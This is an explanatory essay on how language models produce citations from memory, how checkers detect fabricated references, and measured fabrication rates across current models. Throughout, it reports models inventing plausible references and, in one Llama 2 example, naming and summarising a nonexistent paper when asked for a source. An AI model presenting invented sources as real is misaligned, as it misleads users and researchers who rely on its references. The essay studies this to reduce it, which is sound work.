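# Teaching Language Models to Tell a Remembered Source from a Reconstructed One

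## Recalled, inferred and invented citations

A large language model writes by predicting, one piece at a time, how a text continues. When asked for reading on a subject, it will usually give references, which it can write from memory. Many of these name real papers, court cases or books, but others are in the correct format and refer to works that don't exist.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often, and how much they spent. The model gave the title "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". It listed the authors as Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, the year as 2010, and the source as the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, pages 1 to 10.

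This paper does not exist, but much of the reference comes from papers that do. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan published a paper together on product preferences in 2007, though the model got both men's initials wrong. The title starts with "RFM and CLV: Using", as does the title of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee on iso-value curves. The journal is also real, but the rest of the title, the volume and the page numbers are invented. A marketing scholar might well find this reference more convincing than many real ones. The question is whether a model can learn to tell its user which references it remembers and which it has put together like this one.

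### How a reference gets into a model

Training starts from a very large body of text, including web pages, books, academic papers and forum posts. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Repeating this step many times produces a base model. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

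Training treats references like any other text. If thousands of documents cite a paper in the same words, the model learns to give that exact sequence of names, title and numbers a very high probability, and can reproduce it. If only three documents cite it, the weights may hold only a loose association between a surname, a topic and a journal. Researchers call the information in the weights parametric memory. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, explains that this memory normally stays fixed once training ends. Ordinary training also raises the probability of the right token regardless of which document it came from, so a model can learn the content of a reference without any record of where that content appeared.

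A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations and on rewards for good answers. The assistant then responds to a request for papers with a list. Post-training also shapes how readily the assistant answers "I don't know".

With retrieval, a search tool finds documents and puts passages from them into the context window, the text the model can draw on while it answers. The model's weights don't change, but it can now copy a title from the retrieved text. GPT-4.1 had no retrieval in Niimi's tests and relied on parametric memory alone.

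### How a citation arose, and whether it checks out

A citation that a model writes from memory can be recalled, inferred or invented, depending on how the model produced it. A recalled citation reproduces a record of that particular work, stored in the model's weights during training. An inferred citation is one the model pieces together from partial knowledge, such as who works on a topic and where they tend to publish. An invented citation is not based on a stored trace of any particular work.

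The other question is whether the citation is accurate. It may be correct in every detail, match a real work but get some details wrong, or match no work at all, in which case it is fabricated. Niimi looked up 100 references in Google Scholar, five on each of twenty computer science topics. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched an existing paper but had at least one error, and 17 were fabricated.

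Whether a reference is real and whether the model recalled it are separate questions, as the examples in the table show. The named papers come from Niimi, and the other entries are hypothetical.

| | Real | Partly wrong | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | The "Swin Transformer" paper, with every field right | A well-known 2020 paper on retrieval by Lewis and others, with the right title but the wrong year, journal and pages | A fake reference that already stood in the training text |
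| **Inferred** | A likely title for a likely author, who did in fact write it | "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", a real author list under a title that blends several papers | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" |
| **Invented** | A coincidence | A stock title that happens to sit close to a real one | Names, title and journal with nothing behind them but the format |

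A citation's column can be found by looking it up, but its row is harder to determine. Nobody observed GPT-4.1 assembling the RFM reference, so Niimi inferred the process from the resemblance between the reference's parts and real papers. A title that is right word for word suggests recall, though a model could also guess a generic title correctly. A single reference can also be mixed. In the Lewis case, the weights presumably held a strong record of the title and a weak one of the page numbers, and the model filled the gap. It seems best to classify a mixed reference by how the model picked out the work, which makes this one a recalled citation with errors.

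The distinction matters once the model makes a provenance statement, a claim about where a citation came from. Suppose a model truthfully writes that it pieced a reference together from what it knows of the field, and the work turns out to exist. A grader who checks only for existence would mark the statement as a mistake and teach the model to claim a memory it didn't have. A model can also correctly report that it recalls a paper and still get the volume wrong. For the 68 references in Niimi's middle group, whether the work exists doesn't clearly show where the citation came from.

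### How people judge where a memory came from

People have a version of this problem when they are unsure whether they took their medication this morning or only thought about taking it. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the processes by which people work out where a memory came from, and reality monitoring for the narrower task of telling what they perceived from what they imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in 1981, and *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the general framework.

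Its central claim is that memories carry no label for their origin, so people judge the origin from a memory's features. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to keep more traces of the mental effort of imagining them. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell observe in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*. Most of these judgements are quick, but people check more slowly when a mistake would be serious, for instance by recalling that a friend was out of town on the night they seem to remember seeing him at a party.

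*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on how well people distinguish words they perceived from words they imagined. Forty-five volunteers studied familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Some pairs appeared whole, while for others the volunteers had to imagine the second word. Later, they saw the first word of a pair and had to say whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or never met the pair. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of imagining a word, so when they don't, they conclude that they perceived it.

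People also infer sources. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that they must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because the claim suits the paper's politics. They can do this without remembering where they read it. This is the closest human parallel to an inferred citation, and it often works because newspapers have political leanings and researchers have favourite journals.

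In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) applied two terms for failures of human memory to language models. In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but forgets where they learned it. In confabulation, a person produces false memories without meaning to deceive. They objected to the usual word, "hallucination", because it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model has no such experiences. In their example of source amnesia, they asked a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source for its description. The model named a paper that doesn't exist and summarised it.

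"Amnesia" fits this case only loosely, because it suggests that the model once had the source and lost it. A short description of detritivores may draw on hundreds of texts, in which case there is no single paper to remember. The honest answer would have been that the description came from general training and that the model could not name a source.

The comparison with people holds on the main point, that the origin of a memory has to be judged from indirect evidence. It also seems to hold for errors. Johnson and Mitchell hold that accurate and mistaken source judgements arise from the same mechanisms, and Niimi similarly argues that faithful recall and fabrication come from one probabilistic process. If so, we have no reason to expect a separate fabricating mode that a model could simply detect and report.

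The comparison with human source monitoring breaks down because models lack the evidence people use. People judge where a memory came from using details such as the day and place they read a paper. Language models have no lived episodes of this kind, as Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Observation to Intervention*. Engineers can build an external memory that stores a time and a source with each entry, but these records sit outside the weights, and *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns against mistaking them for human recollections. The distinction between perceived and imagined also doesn't carry over neatly, because a model generates every citation from parametric memory internally, whether recalled or invented. The difference is whether training left a trace of that work.

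Another difference is that a model's source may still be in its context window. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, ran a word-pair test on six models from the Gemma and Llama families. For each pair, the model either copied a second word that the researchers supplied or produced its own, and then had to say which it had done. When the question came straight away, every model identified its own words perfectly, but this only required looking back at the text. When the question came after a block of pairs, and the researchers gave no feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of the supplied words and 38% of their own. Most of them could barely tell the two apart and leaned towards answering "supplied", much as Garrison's volunteers leaned towards "perceived". Even then, the words had appeared earlier in the same conversation, so the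 test measures how well a model keeps track of a conversation and is at best weak evidence about whether it can tell what its training stored.

### AUROC and calibration

Much of the evidence on these questions consists of scores that a detector, or the model itself, gives to references to estimate how likely each one is to be fabricated. There are two common ways to grade these scores.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If a detector gives two fabricated references scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three real ones scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one fabricated and one real reference. The detector scores the fabricated reference higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives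 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Ranjan and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, could tell its own words from supplied ones. It got better at this when they told it after each answer whether it had been right. But its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a value of 0.34, and a value below 0.5 means that it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

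Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if a well-calibrated model assigns each of ten references an 80% chance of existing, about eight of them should exist.

A system can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. In Niimi's sample, 83 of the 100 references matched a real paper. A model that gave every reference an 83% chance of existing would have been perfectly calibrated on that sample, but its AUROC would have been 0.5 because it gave real and fabricated references the same score. Conversely, a detector might rank every fabricated reference above every real one while giving both kinds a probability of fabrication above 90%. That detector would help decide which references to check first, but its percentages would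 be badly misleading.

Both measures also need an answer key. Researchers can check which references exist using a library catalogue or a search index, though this takes some labour. No catalogue lists which references a model recalled and which it inferred, so researchers have to build that key from other evidence.

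## Checking whether a cited work exists and supports the claim

Anyone with a search index can check whether a cited work exists and, with more effort, whether it supports the claim. These checks provide part of the answer key, and later tests depend on them because nobody can study how models fabricate references without first knowing which references are fabricated.

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), an audit of research on computing education, reproduces a reference from a 2025 conference paper. The reference credits "Conversing with Copilot: Exploring Prompt Engineering for Solving CS1 Problems Using Natural Language" to Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil and Andrew Petersen. It lists the date as 2024 and the venue as the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference on teaching computer science. Most readers would accept it without checking.

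### From a reference to a verdict

Software first has to find each reference and split it into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier. Mistakes at this stage look like fabrications, because a garbled title matches nothing. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted the references from about 2.5 million papers and failed to match 4.9% of them on the first pass. They then used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. About two thirds of the apparent failures therefore did not come from fabrication. The Copilot reference is simple to extract and has no identifier.

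If the citation includes an identifier, the next step is to look it up. The usual one is a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for each article. The lookup returns the registered record, which shows whether the code belongs to a different work. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper. A working identifier therefore proves only that some work exists. The cited work may also be real even if its identifier doesn't work.

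Web addresses need a slightly different check because real pages disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They concluded that a page had once existed if the archive held a copy, and otherwise counted the address as fabricated. This method mislabels real pages that disappeared before the archive copied them.

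References without a working identifier have to be looked up by title, and the search has to tolerate small differences in spelling and punctuation. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) measures the similarity of two titles as 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and L is the length of the longer title. It accepts a match at 0.9 or above, so two 100-character titles can differ by up to ten characters and still match.

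A title search catches made-up titles, but it also misses real works that the index doesn't cover. Academic indexes leave out American case law, for example, so *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) checked court cases against a separate legal database. Fabricated works can also get into an index. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. Their procedure accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so a fabricated reference could pass once enough authors had copied it.

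The Copilot title exactly matches a real paper's title, so a checker that looked only at titles would pass the reference. Comparing the other fields shows that the real paper came out in 2023 and that none of its three authors appears in the reference. Denny and colleagues found no record of Yang, MacNeil and Petersen ever publishing together.

Many checkers turn this comparison into a score. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe the AtomGPT reference checker, which finds the closest papers in the Semantic Scholar index and calculates

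S = 0.60*t* + 0.25*a* + 0.15*j*

where *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* is the share of the cited authors whose surnames appear on the real paper, and *j* is the similarity of the venues, all on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". The Copilot reference gets 60 points for its title, none for its authors and at most 15 for its venue, which makes it "partial". No reference with a perfectly copied title can score below 60. If the venue matches too, one correct surname in five is enough for "verified".

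Unclear cases then go to a language model with web search. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, first looked up each reference in the OpenAlex index by DOI or title. If a reference didn't fully match, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for it. This step can find works that the index lacks and recognise a preprint and a journal article as versions of the same paper, but paywalls limit it. When Naboulsi had a model re-check 6,852 citations, it left 188 undecided, and its notes on at least 45 of them mention blocked access. For the Copilot reference, a web search should find the 2023 paper and nothing by the three listed authors, so the verdict is that the reference is fabricated.

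The last step is to get the text, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. A trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure doesn't support the claim that the drug prevents strokes, even if the reference is accurate. People also cite works for claims they don't support. Denny and colleagues mention an earlier study that found computing education researchers sometimes misstated the conclusions of papers they cited.

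Most large studies of fabricated references don't check whether the cited work supports the claim. Topaz and colleagues didn't attempt it, and Zhao and colleagues call it an open problem. Naboulsi included a category for real works that don't support the claim, but none of about 40,000 citations fell into it. That seems implausible, and Naboulsi reports that for legal citations the model tended to confirm only that a case existed. Even confirming that a work supports the claim wouldn't show that the model citing it had used it.

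### When a wrong detail makes a fabrication

Many references are only partly correct, so a checker needs a rule for partial errors. Under Naboulsi's rule, a reference to a real work with the wrong year or venue has a metadata error but still counts as real, while a real title with another work's authors counts as a fabrication. A reader can still find the work if only the year is wrong, but a reference that combines one work's title with another work's authors describes something nobody wrote. The Copilot reference has both faults, so it counts as a fabrication.

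The rule doesn't cover one common case. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, 7,581 references had a title and an identifier that led to the same real paper. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the rest. Such a reference still identifies a particular paper, so it seems best to call this a metadata error, though a serious one for the people it leaves out.

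Other studies use different criteria. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, counts a wrong venue as a hallucination. It also counts a wrong year, unless the difference is between a preprint and the final version. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted a reference as confirmed at 80 points, so a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors would be confirmed. The Copilot reference would fail Naser's check only because its year is also wrong.

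The table applies each rule to the Copilot reference, assuming that Naser's score gives no credit for a year that is off by one.

| Study | What decides the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Title | Exists |
| Topaz and colleagues | Title and a working identifier | Partial match |
| Neralla and colleagues | Weighted score for title, authors and venue | Partial |
| Naser | Weighted score for title, authors and year | Fabricated |
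| *CiteAudit* | Errors in any field, with some allowance for versions | Fabricated |
| Naboulsi | Whether the reference still identifies the real work | Fabricated |

Fabrication rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable, even when the models are the same.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Database lookup alone does badly. Naboulsi ran 40,840 model-written citations through five databases and could not verify 35.4% of them. On a separate sample of 50 citations, the lookup agreed with Naboulsi's hand-assigned labels only 46% of the time. The main problem was that the lookup couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works the databases don't cover.

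Adding a language model with web search as a judge raised the agreement to 96%, but 88% of the citations in the sample were real, so a checker that called everything real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi then labelled 150 more citations, deliberately including more fabricated ones. The full pipeline was right on 71.9% of these after weighting, compared with 54.6% for calling everything real.

When the judge overruled the databases and declared a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45, but its verdicts of "fabricated" were right only 48 times out of 60. Accuracy was lowest, at 12 out of 20, for citations that the databases had confirmed as real and the judge had therefore never examined. Naboulsi had the judge go back over the citations at risk, which raised the measured fabrication rate in one experimental condition from 57% to 74%.

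Partway through the work, the judge also began to search less, and its share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. The searching later recovered but the share of "fabricated" verdicts didn't, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. One person made all the hand labels, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

Chen and colleagues' pipeline appeared to do better. Two experts reviewed 200 of its labels and agreed with 93%. This figure also needs a baseline, because no model in the study got more than 10.5% of its references right in every field. A checker that labeled every reference as not fully correct would seldom have been wrong. Naser checked for the opposite error by having a model with web search recheck 75 supposedly fabricated references, and found that eight were real.

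Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker on 100 fake references. The company GPTZero had found them by scanning 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and its staff had confirmed each by hand. The checker labelled 66 of them "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Its recall, the share of fakes it catches, was therefore 66%, or 94% if "partial" counts as a catch. It relied mostly on author names to spot the fakes, since many had titles close to real ones. The test may have been fairly easy, because GPTZero's own automated checker had already caught every reference in the set.

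Neralla and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only fakes can't show how often a checker wrongly flags real references. A program that labelled every reference "likely hallucinated" would have scored 100%. This matters because fakes are rare in published work. If 4 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a checker that catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will produce about 50 false alarms and about 4 correct flags.

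Sakai and colleagues found many false alarms when they checked their flagged references by hand. Of 2,256 papers with a single flagged reference, only 123, or 5.5%, contained a fabricated one. The share rose to 61% for papers with four flags, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained at least one fabricated reference. If a checker's verdicts were used as training labels, each false alarm would teach a model to treat a real work as fabricated.

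### Fabricated references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many unmatched references came from language models without judging each one. They checked 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, but their share held roughly steady until late 2022. The researchers attributed the rise above that baseline to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law.

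This gives an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, if the trend up to August lasted to the end of the year. The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level, and it can't identify which references are fabricated. It also checks only titles, so it misses cases like the Copilot reference. The link to language models still looks solid, because papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references.

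Most fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers that otherwise look normal, which makes them hard for reviewers to spot. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

Audits that confirm each case by hand give much smaller numbers but show the same rise. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. Papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 (about 0.3%) to 275 in 2025 (about 2.6%). They checked only references that mentioned these venues or arXiv, so the true numbers are probably higher. GPTZero's 100 fake references came from 53 papers, about 1% of those it scanned. Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 fabricated references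 in the SIGCSE Technical Symposium's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers.

Sakai and colleagues note that authors may have copied a fabricated reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager that already contained the error, rather than getting it directly from a model. A language model trained on such papers could then recall the fabricated reference just as it would a real one.

### Fabrication rates of current models

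Audits of published papers count only the fabricated references that authors and editors missed, so researchers have to ask models for references directly to find out how often they fabricate them. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models without web search 69 biomedical passages, each with one reference removed, and asked for the missing reference in full. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, meaning the title matched nothing in four indexes.

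Newer models did better, but 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026 were still fabricated, and only 31.8% were right in every field the researchers checked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 54.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 48.1%. The newest model in the study is from May 2026, so later models may do better.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, explaining that it couldn't give reliable details. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%.

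The task probably raises these rates. The models had to supply a complete reference for a particular sentence, and 50 of the 69 passages originally had a fabricated one, so a fitting real paper may not always have existed. Rates also vary widely in other tests without search. Naser tested ten mostly smaller models and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten fabricated more when asked for recent work than for foundational work. *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, including 51% for GPT-5.

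Search seems to help a lot, though the evidence is thinner. In mid-2025, Hell, Vovk and colleagues asked three systems with web search for literature on eight research projects (*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, 2026). They classed 22 of the 641 references (3%) as fabricated and 408 (64%) as real papers with at least one wrong detail.

The 3% fabrication rate is probably too low. Hell and colleagues first followed each reference's DOI or link, and if it led to any real paper, they never classed the reference as fabricated. They classed it as perfect if the details matched and as a metadata mismatch if they didn't. In 54 of the mismatches, the title, first author, year and journal all differed from those of the linked paper. Some of these references may be fictitious works with a borrowed DOI, though others may be real works with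 a wrong one. Counting all 54 as fabricated would raise the rate to about 12%.

In a July 2026 repeat of one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, all 40 references checked were correct in every field. This is the most encouraging result for a recent model, but it covers a single topic. Even if the references were independent, finding no fabrications in 40 would be compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 7%.

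*GhostCite*, by contrast, found that online search had no consistent effect on the models it tested. A model with a search tool may still miss the right page or copy from it inaccurately. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked web addresses from ten systems with search and found that between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when writing long research reports. Giving models a tool to check their own links cut the share of dead links to below 1% in the three models they tried.

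In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested an easier task, giving GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asking for the full reference. With search available, the models fabricated only 1.8% of the fields, but just 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. That share rose to 78.3% when the models revised their answers against records from a bibliographic service.

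Field accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take the gap as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. The gap may also reflect search engines' poor coverage of new papers, which is how Rao and Callison-Burch explain a further drop between papers from 2025 and 2026. Clearer evidence of memory comes from 49 requests, 48 of them for famous papers, that GPT-5 answered without searching. It got 85.1% of the fields right. Looking up a correct reference would not show whether GPT-5 had remembered it or copied it from a web page.

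## Separating recall from a lucky guess

A model can also guess a reference correctly with no search tool and no memory of the work. If asked for a survey of graph neural networks, it might write "Graph Neural Networks: A Survey" and credit a well-known researcher in the field. A paper with such a generic title has a fair chance of existing, and if it does, an existence check would pass it whether or not the model remembered the paper.

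Whether a source exists is therefore a poor training label, because it would reward the model for claiming to remember sources it guessed correctly. Developers need examples where they already know whether the model recalled the source.

### How much a model can guess

Models guess even when they reproduce text from their training data. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied passages from the public training data of the Pythia models. They chose passages where the model, given 32 tokens, writes the next 32 exactly. They classed a passage as guessed if the opening largely determined the rest, for instance through repetition, and otherwise as recalled. A significant share of the passages were guesses.

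*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) had earlier put passages that a model memorises after seeing them only a few times in a separate class. Dentan and colleagues found no distinct pattern for that class in the models' attention (the weights that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones), and suspect that memory from a few exposures may be an illusion. If so, an exact reference to an obscure paper deserves more suspicion than one to a famous paper. However, their evidence comes from a single model family.

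Asking a model about papers too new for it to have seen gives an estimate of how well it can guess. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of papers dated between May 2023 and August 2026 and asked it to describe their methods and findings. Another model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. The monthly average fell from 87.9 in November to 52.6 in December, presumably because the model's training data became sparse around then. A model may therefore be able to score about 50 by guessing from little more than the title.

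The same method would work for references. Suppose a model names the right journal for 20% of papers published after its training and for 60% of older papers. If it is always right when it remembers, and guesses equally well otherwise, the share *r* that it remembers satisfies

0.6 = *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*)

which gives *r* = 0.5. Of every 60 correct journals, the model would have remembered 50 and guessed 10. This costs little, but it doesn't show which 10 were guesses. New topics may also be harder to guess about than old ones, which would make the estimate of guessing too low.

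### Citation counts as a stand-in for exposure

A heavily cited paper appears in more reference lists, blog posts and course pages, so a model has probably seen it more often. Citation counts are the easiest evidence of recall to collect because they are free and require no access to the training data.

Niimi studied 100 references generated by GPT-4.1, of which 15 were correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 were fabricated. For works that existed, Niimi measured how closely the generated reference resembled the true record, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Across 81 of the 83 existing works, similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count, which therefore accounted for about 56% of the variation in similarity.

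Niimi also proposed two thresholds. A curve fitted to the data has its midpoint at about 90 citations, which Niimi takes as the point where GPT-4.1 starts to shift from piecing references together to recalling them. Near-perfect reproduction seemed to begin at about 1,200 citations. This second threshold is based on the lowest citation count, 1,248, in the region where similarity clusters near 1, rather than on the fitted curve.

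A citation count above the upper threshold doesn't guarantee a correct reference. Niimi gives four examples of references with errors, all to works with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations. The similarity score is also lenient, since a reference with made-up co-authors, journal, volume and pages still got 0.80. The sample is small and comes from a single model.

GPT-4.1 also chose the works itself. A paper with 90 citations entered the sample only if the model named it, so the thresholds may not hold for a typical paper with 90 citations. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by sampling 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields, spread as evenly over citation levels as the supply of papers allowed. They gave three models each paper's title and year and asked for its authors. Their error rate is the share of names in the combined true and generated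 lists that appear in only one of the two.

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for every model. For papers with more than 4,096, it was still 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models and task differ from Niimi's, but these results don't support a cutoff at 1,200 citations. Within each field, the rank correlation between citations and errors was between −0.23 and −0.55, so citation counts only roughly separate remembered papers from forgotten ones.

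Zhong and colleagues also found that a model can fail to recall a paper's authors and still pick them from a list. When they showed GPT-4o four author lists and asked which was correct, it scored 79% for the least-cited papers, after the same correction for guessing as above. They conclude that the model has stored information it can't retrieve. It may instead match the title to stored information about what some of the authors work on. Accuracy dropped when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, which fits this explanation, but it stayed well above chance. Either way, a wrong author list doesn't show that the model had nothing stored about the paper.

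### Searching the training text

A more direct approach is to search the model's training text for the work. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that makes this practical. The index sorts every position in a body of text alphabetically by the words that follow, so a search can find a phrase quickly, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. It takes seven bytes per token, or about seven terabytes for a trillion tokens, and runs from disk without specialised chips.

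*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to search the 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training text, keeps those with the least common wording, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds on a 64-processor server with 40 terabytes of fast storage.

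The main limitation is that the developer must release the training data. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's, so nobody outside the company can search it for the references in Niimi's sample. Researchers can search a public text collection instead, but then they have to assume that the model was trained on similar text.

Searches also miss a lot. Zhong and colleagues searched the OLMo data for 6,048 papers by title and first author. The average number of hits rose with citations, but the median was zero in every group up to 4,096 citations. When they capitalised each word of the title, the average for the most-cited group fell from 661 to 18. OLMoTrace also breaks matches at full stops, which are common in references, so it would tend to find a title and an author list separately. A better search would try several spellings and require the title and a surname to appear in the same document.

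Finding a reference in the training data doesn't prove that the model recalled it, because the model may have been trained on the reference without retaining it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer.

Finding no exact match in the training data is also weak evidence. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the surviving completions came from near-copies, shorter fragments or simple patterns such as counting.

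A near-copy of a reference, such as one in another citation style, still records the same work, so a model that learned from it has recalled the work. Corpus search therefore seems most useful for ruling recall out. If a thorough search finds no document with both the title and an author, the model probably inferred or invented the reference. Many hits make recall plausible but don't prove it.

### Training on documents with known exposure

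Researchers can separate recall from lucky guesses by controlling what a model sees in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on ordinary web text, into which they inserted passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items with zero insertions show how often a model guesses correctly, and the random assignment ensures that frequently inserted items aren't systematically easier to guess. Comparisons based on citation counts lack this control, because famous papers may also be more predictable.

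Some of the biographies describe made-up people, with details such as birthplace, university, email address and a long random identifier. The models could memorise one detail from a document and not another. The result also depended on how much information the prompt contained. The larger model, trained on 100 billion tokens, picked the right missing detail almost every time after 16 insertions when the prompt included the other details. It did much worse with only the person's name. A model may likewise give the correct reference when the user supplies the title, but a wrong one when the user supplies only a topic.

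A model can forget text it saw during training. When Wei and colleagues inserted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. The same number of insertions also left a weaker memory in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. No fixed number of exposures therefore guarantees recall, and the numbers from these models won't carry over to commercial ones, which train on far more text.

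The drawback is the cost of training a model from scratch. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced it by running ten experiments in a single training run, changing only 1.8% of the training text in total. In one experiment, a program regularly tested how well the model knew a set of fictional facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the training text. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. A citation experiment could share a run in the same way, using fictional references instead of fictional facts. BioCite, a synthetic corpus for training models to name their source documents, offers similar control on a smaller scale.

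Controlled exposure gives the most trustworthy labels, but only for small models and artificial documents. For references from a commercial model, researchers have to combine weaker clues, such as which parts of the reference are correct.

### Which parts of a reference models get right

Chen and colleagues asked nine open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for references on 50 computer science topics. They requested 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in eight citation styles, which produced 108,000 references. Accuracy varied with the number of references requested, but not measurably with the style. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base got 57.1% of its titles right when asked for five references and 32.5% when asked for fifteen. Across the models, the first two references in a list had clearly fewer errors than the rest, and accuracy levelled off from the third onwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that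 models list the references they remember most reliably first.

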